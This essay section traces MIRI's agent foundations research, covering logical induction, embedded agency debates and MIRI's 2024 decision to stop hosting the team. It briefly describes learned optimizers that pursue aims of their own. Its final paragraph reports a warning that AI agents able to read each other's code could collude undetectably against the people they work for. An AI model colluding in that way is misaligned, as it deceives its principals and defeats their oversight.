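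There is now slightly more evidence about Solomonoff induction. Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on AIXI's problems with embeddedness, commented under Altair's essay that he had expected language models to be reasonably good at imitating Solomonoff's predictions without extra training, and that they apparently are. He also mentioned a result by Peter Bloem, in which a model predicted text better after first being trained on similar artificial data. Wyeth calls this "very loose". His expectation was at least a successful prediction about real AI systems, though nobody has used it to make such a system safer.

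### Can an ideal theory be about an embedded agent?

In 2018, the blogger nostalgebraist raised an objection more specific to embedded agency. Solomonoff induction, logical induction and ideal Bayesian reasoning all consider a huge range of strategies and rely most on those that have done best so far. But none of these procedures is among the strategies it considers. Like AIXI, Solomonoff induction considers only what a computer could run, but is itself uncomputable.

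An agent inside the world has to use a feasible strategy, and the ideal theory doesn't help it choose one. You could say that a chess expert approximates the rule "consult every possible chess player, weighted by past results". The expert's moves might fit the rule quite well, but you would know nothing about how the expert finds them. On this view, anyone who takes embeddedness seriously should give up on theories of this kind rather than hope for an embedded version.

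Shah agreed that a search over everything offers little guidance on what to do when you can't search over everything. But he thought the conclusion went too far, because Bayes' rule helps people weigh evidence even when they have only a few hypotheses in mind. They are still searching, just over a much smaller set. He was more sympathetic to the objection as applied to reasoners who already know every logical truth.

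In 2020 Ngo restated his objection as a doubt that rationality has a meaningful limit. One organism can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" may not mean anything, and perfect rationality may not either. Demski partly agreed, and said that agent foundations might have put too much emphasis on the limit. But he saw logical induction as a step away from it, because it is about how a reasoner with limited computing power improves.

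Garrabrant and Demski could accept much of nostalgebraist's argument, since they also think that theories made for agents like Alexei don't carry over to agents like Emmy. The argument is a problem for them mainly if they expect the replacement theories to resemble the old ones.

### Other ways to become less confused

In a 2020 comment on Rice's post, Ngo supported deconfusion but disagreed with MIRI's approach to it. He was excited about conceptual research, but he expected it to produce an imprecise theory and didn't see why precise mathematics was the way to get there. He wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science and less on logic. He pointed out that people can learn a lot about how voltage, current and resistance are related before they know that electricity is a flow of electrons. Similarly, he thought the best way to find out what intelligence is would be to study how it works.

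This is a more serious problem for "Embedded Curiosities" than the argument about momentum, because Ngo accepts the goal. One commenter on Rice's post replied that studying reasoning mathematically tends to improve people's informal ideas too, and can show them that they were using the wrong concepts. Another suggested asking which research will still be missing when mainstream researchers reach advanced AI. By that test, an unpopular subject could deserve priority even if it solves only part of the problem. This is a reason for a few people to work on logic puzzles, but it isn't a reason to think that logic puzzles are more enlightening than cognitive science.

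The research could also do harm. Wei Dai has defended decision theory as a way to understand how AI systems might fail, but he has also said that one reason he no longer works on decision theory is the risk of speeding up AI. Rice and Manheim note that this objection applies even to the incidental utility case. In *What just happened*, a retrospective discussion of AI alignment, one participant argues nearly the opposite, saying that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". The institute began by trying to understand agency instead of spending a lot of money and computing power on systems that nobody understood.

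### How could anyone tell whether it is working?

Soares judges a result by whether it leaves people less confused. Outsiders can't easily apply that test when MIRI keeps most new results private, so they have trouble telling slow progress from no progress.

Insiders can also find it hard to judge progress. Thomas Kwa described working with Soares on a research project that ended in 2023. In one exercise about free will, Asher drives past a cliff without swerving off it. Asher feels able to have swerved, but couldn't have if the universe is deterministic. Kwa first thought that "could" simply had two meanings. He later came to think that if you stop there, you lose the conflict between the two intuitions, which might have led you to a new decision theory. A commenter objected that some questions have several right answers or none, and that a person who can see only one answer will feel unconfused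 while still being confused. If that is right, feeling less confused is a poor measure of progress.

The project's members also kept ideas private, in case Soares's way of thinking helped people build more powerful AI. Kwa later said they had too little evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

Both sides cited the history of biology. Kwa repeated another researcher's point that John von Neumann worked out from first principles that heredity must be digital, but that discovering the structure of DNA required X-ray data. A commenter trained in neuroscience replied that Erwin Schrödinger had predicted in 1944 that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", and that this prediction guided the search. The same commenter thought neuroscience had collected data for a hundred years and understood very little because it lacked a theory of which data mattered. Someone else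 pointed out that DNA isn't a crystal inside cells, so Schrödinger's reasoning may have been wrong.

In August 2025, Altair defended working without experiments. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed an experiment next. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and he didn't think existing AI models behaved like them. He believes people already have enough information about agents but haven't understood it, much as Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have worked out the theory of computation without knowing about transistors.

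An anonymous commenter objected that people hear about the pure mathematics that later proved useful, but not about the far larger amount that never did. The commenter also argued that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that people and current AI models are agents we can already study. If a theory applies to neither of them, the commenter asked, why expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI? Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of ideas that came more from thinking than from experiment, including relativity and Turing machines, and added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The anonymous commenter replied that experiments are supposed to work this way, since they show people which theories to discard.

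Altair said the commenter had taken his claim as stronger than he meant. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match reality, and plans to test his theory once he has one. After a little over three years he still didn't have one, and he thought it might take a few more. When Nate Showell compared the field to string theory, Altair said he wanted to make testable predictions about current and near-future AI systems, and Showell asked to see some. Altair's position is reasonable for someone early in a hard problem, but someone working on a theory that will never succeed could say the same thing for years.

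The complaint has become sharper as AI systems have improved. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a more recent essay, accuses the field of hiding its assumptions behind metaphors and then formalising the metaphors too soon. A commenter on the essay had ended a talk on agent foundations in Tokyo by asking whether ChatGPT uses logical induction and whether Claude contains the abstractions that one of the theories predicts. The commenter also asked why hardly anyone had tried the mathematics on these systems, since it is supposed to apply to any agent.

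Another commenter replied that nobody can experiment on superintelligence before it exists, and that making a little progress on a problem that matters is better than solving one that probably doesn't. Others thought current models provide at least some evidence about what superintelligence will be like. The commenter agreed that they might, but pointed out that an AI could invent a completely different way of building AI.

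## What did the research produce, and why did MIRI stop hosting it?

Soares wanted people to judge MIRI's research by whether it left them less confused. Logical induction is the fairest result to judge this way, because it came out with full proofs two years before "Embedded Curiosities" and other theorists have had a decade to use it.

### Logical induction

If you know how to calculate the 87,653rd decimal digit of π but haven't done it, you should presumably put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) points out that standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, that is a logical truth, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

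People had known about this problem since at least 1950. Several had proposed letting a reasoner ignore a logical connection until someone proves it, but that leaves open what probability the reasoner should use in the meantime. It wasn't even clear what would count as a solution. The paper lists 17 properties that people had wanted from one, and some of them conflict. For example, no computable method can end up with fully consistent beliefs and also become certain of every true generalization as it sees more instances.

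Garrabrant and colleagues model a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it must buy or sell that share. Each day, a theorem prover releases a few more theorems. The traders are fairly fast computer programs that place orders based on the prices (their running time can grow only as a fixed power of the number of days). The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

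Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the sentence on day *t*, the trader has risked at most 50 cents times *t*. After that, its gains grow by 50 cents a day without limit, so this market fails the test. A trader can also make money without knowing what a sentence means. If "A" and "not not A" have different prices, it can buy the cheaper one and sell the other. Each trader in effect corrects one kind of mistake, and the prices have to hold up against all the traders at once.

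The traders must also adjust their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise no price would settle the market for a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false at 50 cents or above, so they should sell. If they switch gradually from buying to selling, there is some price in between at which they do neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that a computable logical inductor exists. They merge the traders into one "supertrader", add more of them each day, and set prices at which it doesn't trade.

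The researchers designed the method to have just two of the 17 properties, being computable and being hard to exploit, and then proved that ten others follow. The prices settle on consistent probabilities. For a distant digit of π, the price of each possible value approaches 10% if no fast program can predict the digit better. A logical inductor also learns to assign high probabilities to statements that fit a pattern long before it can check them. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

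By Soares's standard this is a success. In 2016 people went from a list of desired properties, without knowing which were compatible, to a single condition that implies most of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues still call it only a partial solution. The algorithm is far too slow to use, they have no good bound on how long its beliefs take to become reasonable, and it can't choose what to think about. It also isn't guaranteed to have reasonable beliefs about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In 1993, for example, a mathematician could say sensible things about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A logical inductor might too, but nobody has proved that its beliefs about that case stay reasonable as its probability that the theorem is false shrinks towards zero.

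The five-and-ten problem is a question of this kind, since the agent has to ask what would happen if its own program returned an answer that it doesn't in fact return. So logical induction contributed a lot to the theory of belief but much less to the theory of choice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) starts from choice instead. Its agent faces decisions repeatedly, tests every hypothesis it can compute efficiently infinitely many times, and follows those that deliver the high rewards they predict. If it faced the two banknotes repeatedly, it would presumably keep trying the $10.

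Other theorists have taken up logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, applies it to a problem about programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and either finds one within its time limit or doesn't. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and adjust it during the search. This is evidence that the idea is useful to people who didn't invent it, though so far they have used it for more theory.

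### Inner optimizers and finite factored sets

The work on subsystem alignment led to a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper applies to machine learning the worry that a search for good programs will find one with aims of its own. In its *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI credited the paper with most of that year's progress on subsystem alignment. Its five authors were Garrabrant, Evan Hubinger, who had been an intern at MIRI, and three outside collaborators. This work probably spread further than any other part of the programme. Alignment researchers who have no interest in Löb's theorem now use the term "inner alignment" for whether a trained system's own goals match the ones its developers trained it for.

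Garrabrant's next large project was about time. Statisticians often infer what causes what using Judea Pearl's methods, which represent causes as arrows between variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) instead starts with a set of possible outcomes and splits it into independent factors, much as you can describe a roll of two dice by giving the red number and the blue number. The red number counts as earlier than the total because the total depends on both factors and the red number depends on only one of them. Garrabrant calls variables with no factor in common, such as the red and blue numbers, orthogonal. He proves that a conditional version of orthogonality holds exactly when the variables are conditionally independent under every probability distribution that respects the factors.

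An embedded agent could use something like finite factored sets, because it has to work out which facts come before its choice and which come after, without a diagram that marks its own decision. But finite factored sets seem to have had far less influence outside the programme than logical induction or the work on inner optimizers.

### Garrabrant's predictions

MIRI also tried to measure its progress. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each research area that year, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). He graded the published work the following spring.

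| Area | Predicted for 2018 | Garrabrant's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Three areas fell short of his predictions and none exceeded them. World-models, the area that includes logical induction, scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016, then 2 in 2017. The *Embedded Agency* series came under "other".

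MIRI warned readers not to treat the grades as a measure of its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected. The warning is fair, but the grades still suggest that public progress had slowed by the time the series came out. One of the better results made logical induction look a little less necessary. Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, found a Bayesian solution to one of the problems that had originally led people to look for non-Bayesian methods. Garrabrant gave this result a 2 but counted it towards 2017. MIRI decided not to register predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell how much it would publish.

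### Why MIRI parted with the team

In January 2024, Malo Bourgon announced that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Bourgon, who became chief executive when Soares became president (Stewart, 2024, *april 2024 newsletter*), wrote that MIRI had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, which made an international agreement look less hopeless.

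Bourgon also quoted Soares's 2020 verdict that a research push had "largely failed". That push was the engineering-heavy research MIRI began in 2017, not agent foundations. MIRI had kept the agent foundations team the same size in 2021 and 2022, but hadn't tried to expand it.

The team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become steadily more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff considered giving the team a new focus or letting it run independently while MIRI handled its money, but decided against both. They praised the team for "some stellar work".

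The stated reason is therefore about timing, and it fits what Garrabrant said in 2018, that research like his was more likely to help if powerful AI was a long way off. Someone could stop funding the research for this reason and still think it was excellent.

In the comments on MIRI's LessWrong post of the newsletter, a reader asked why MIRI, which was campaigning for a pause in AI development, wouldn't support research that people would need to make use of the extra time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it. He added that he personally considered the work net-positive, and that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more.

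Bensinger's answer suggests that time wasn't the only worry, because otherwise the research should have looked attractive as something to do during a pause. Bourgon's announcement also suggests this, since he wrote that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. According to a note in the announcement, Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all, and should first find ways to make themselves smarter. But nobody at MIRI gave as a reason that the questions in *Embedded Agency* had turned out to be the wrong ones.

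Some people wanted MIRI to keep more of its research. Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the January announcement. She thought that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that it could draw on its experience in agent foundations to produce theory that regulators could use. One commenter on LessWrong at first thought that dropping the team was "a really bad move" and drafted an open letter against it, because the commenter wanted this kind of research to be ready for a time when AI systems might help carry it out. After talking to the team, the commenter decided that the team would be better off raising its own money than staying at an organization with little hope for its work, and began helping it find a new home.

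Later in 2024, a member of MIRI's communications staff replied to a forum post by Roko that MIRI was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before".

### The work since then

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, written in August 2024, Demski said that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and asked readers for donations. He planned to carry on with much the same research, because he thought confusion about concepts such as human values was still what held AI safety back, but he no longer wanted to do it in secret. There had always been an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but he had never been clear what. Soares had expected privacy to help MIRI's researchers think, but Demski, who had worked under the policy, thought that secrecy slowed the research down because people outside couldn't respond to it.

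Demski's main question is when one intelligence can trust another, including a changed version of itself. An agent that can rewrite itself will keep its safety-relevant properties only if it trusts a successor that has them. The agent can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, so it has to rely on something more general, such as knowing the successor's goals.

Grants and donations have funded Demski's work in 2025 and 2026. He wrote "Understanding Trust" with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, who had joined the project through a mentoring programme. "Understanding Trust" treats self-modification as a special kind of action that always works and has known effects. In its successor, "Communication & Trust", any action might disrupt the agent's own computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement, but it makes the agent less like Alexei and more like Emmy.

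At the start of 2026, Demski was hopeful about "Condensation", Eisenstat's theory of how a mind might organize what it knows into concepts. Demski thinks it may soon help researchers define agency and alignment in a way that still works when an agent changes its basic picture of the world. That would be the kind of deconfusion that "Embedded Curiosities" called for, but the theory has not yet achieved it.

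Other researchers have returned to an older MIRI idea that lets an agent like AIXI consider worlds containing agents like itself. In 2015, MIRI's researchers did this with a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and "perhaps underappreciated". They think its one serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how such an agent would improve itself.

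*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, written by Hutter and others, mostly researchers at Google, builds on both the reflective oracle and the *Embedded Agency* series. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else. Suppose two copies of such an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Under classical game theory, both copies should betray. But each agent can notice that its copy will probably do whatever it does, and so it cooperates. This is one answer to whether Emmy should decide as if she were steering one robot or two. Many decision theorists would reject it, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

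### The essay's premises and later AI

Garrabrant and Demski expected that people could build powerful AI without understanding agency, and they were right. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes AI's recent gains in mathematics and programming to training large models on human data and then improving them by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works. Developers didn't need a theory of embedded agents to do this.

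That was the easier half of the argument to get right, since many people who saw no value in MIRI's research expected the same. It doesn't show that the theory would have made these models safer. Nobody has finished the theory or used it to train a frontier model, so there is no such model to compare today's models with.

The Google paper also bears on the claim that people trying to make AI more capable won't clear up the confusion along the way. It aims to make AI agents better at negotiating and cooperating, and it argues that standard reinforcement learning does badly at this partly because it treats the agent as separate from its world. Garrabrant and Demski made the same complaint. So some capability researchers have taken up the problem, though they started from work that MIRI had already done.

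Their purpose is also close to what worried Soares when he decided to keep most new results private. Agents that understand one another better would be more capable but not necessarily safer. *Math for AI safety* warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for, in ways those people couldn't detect.
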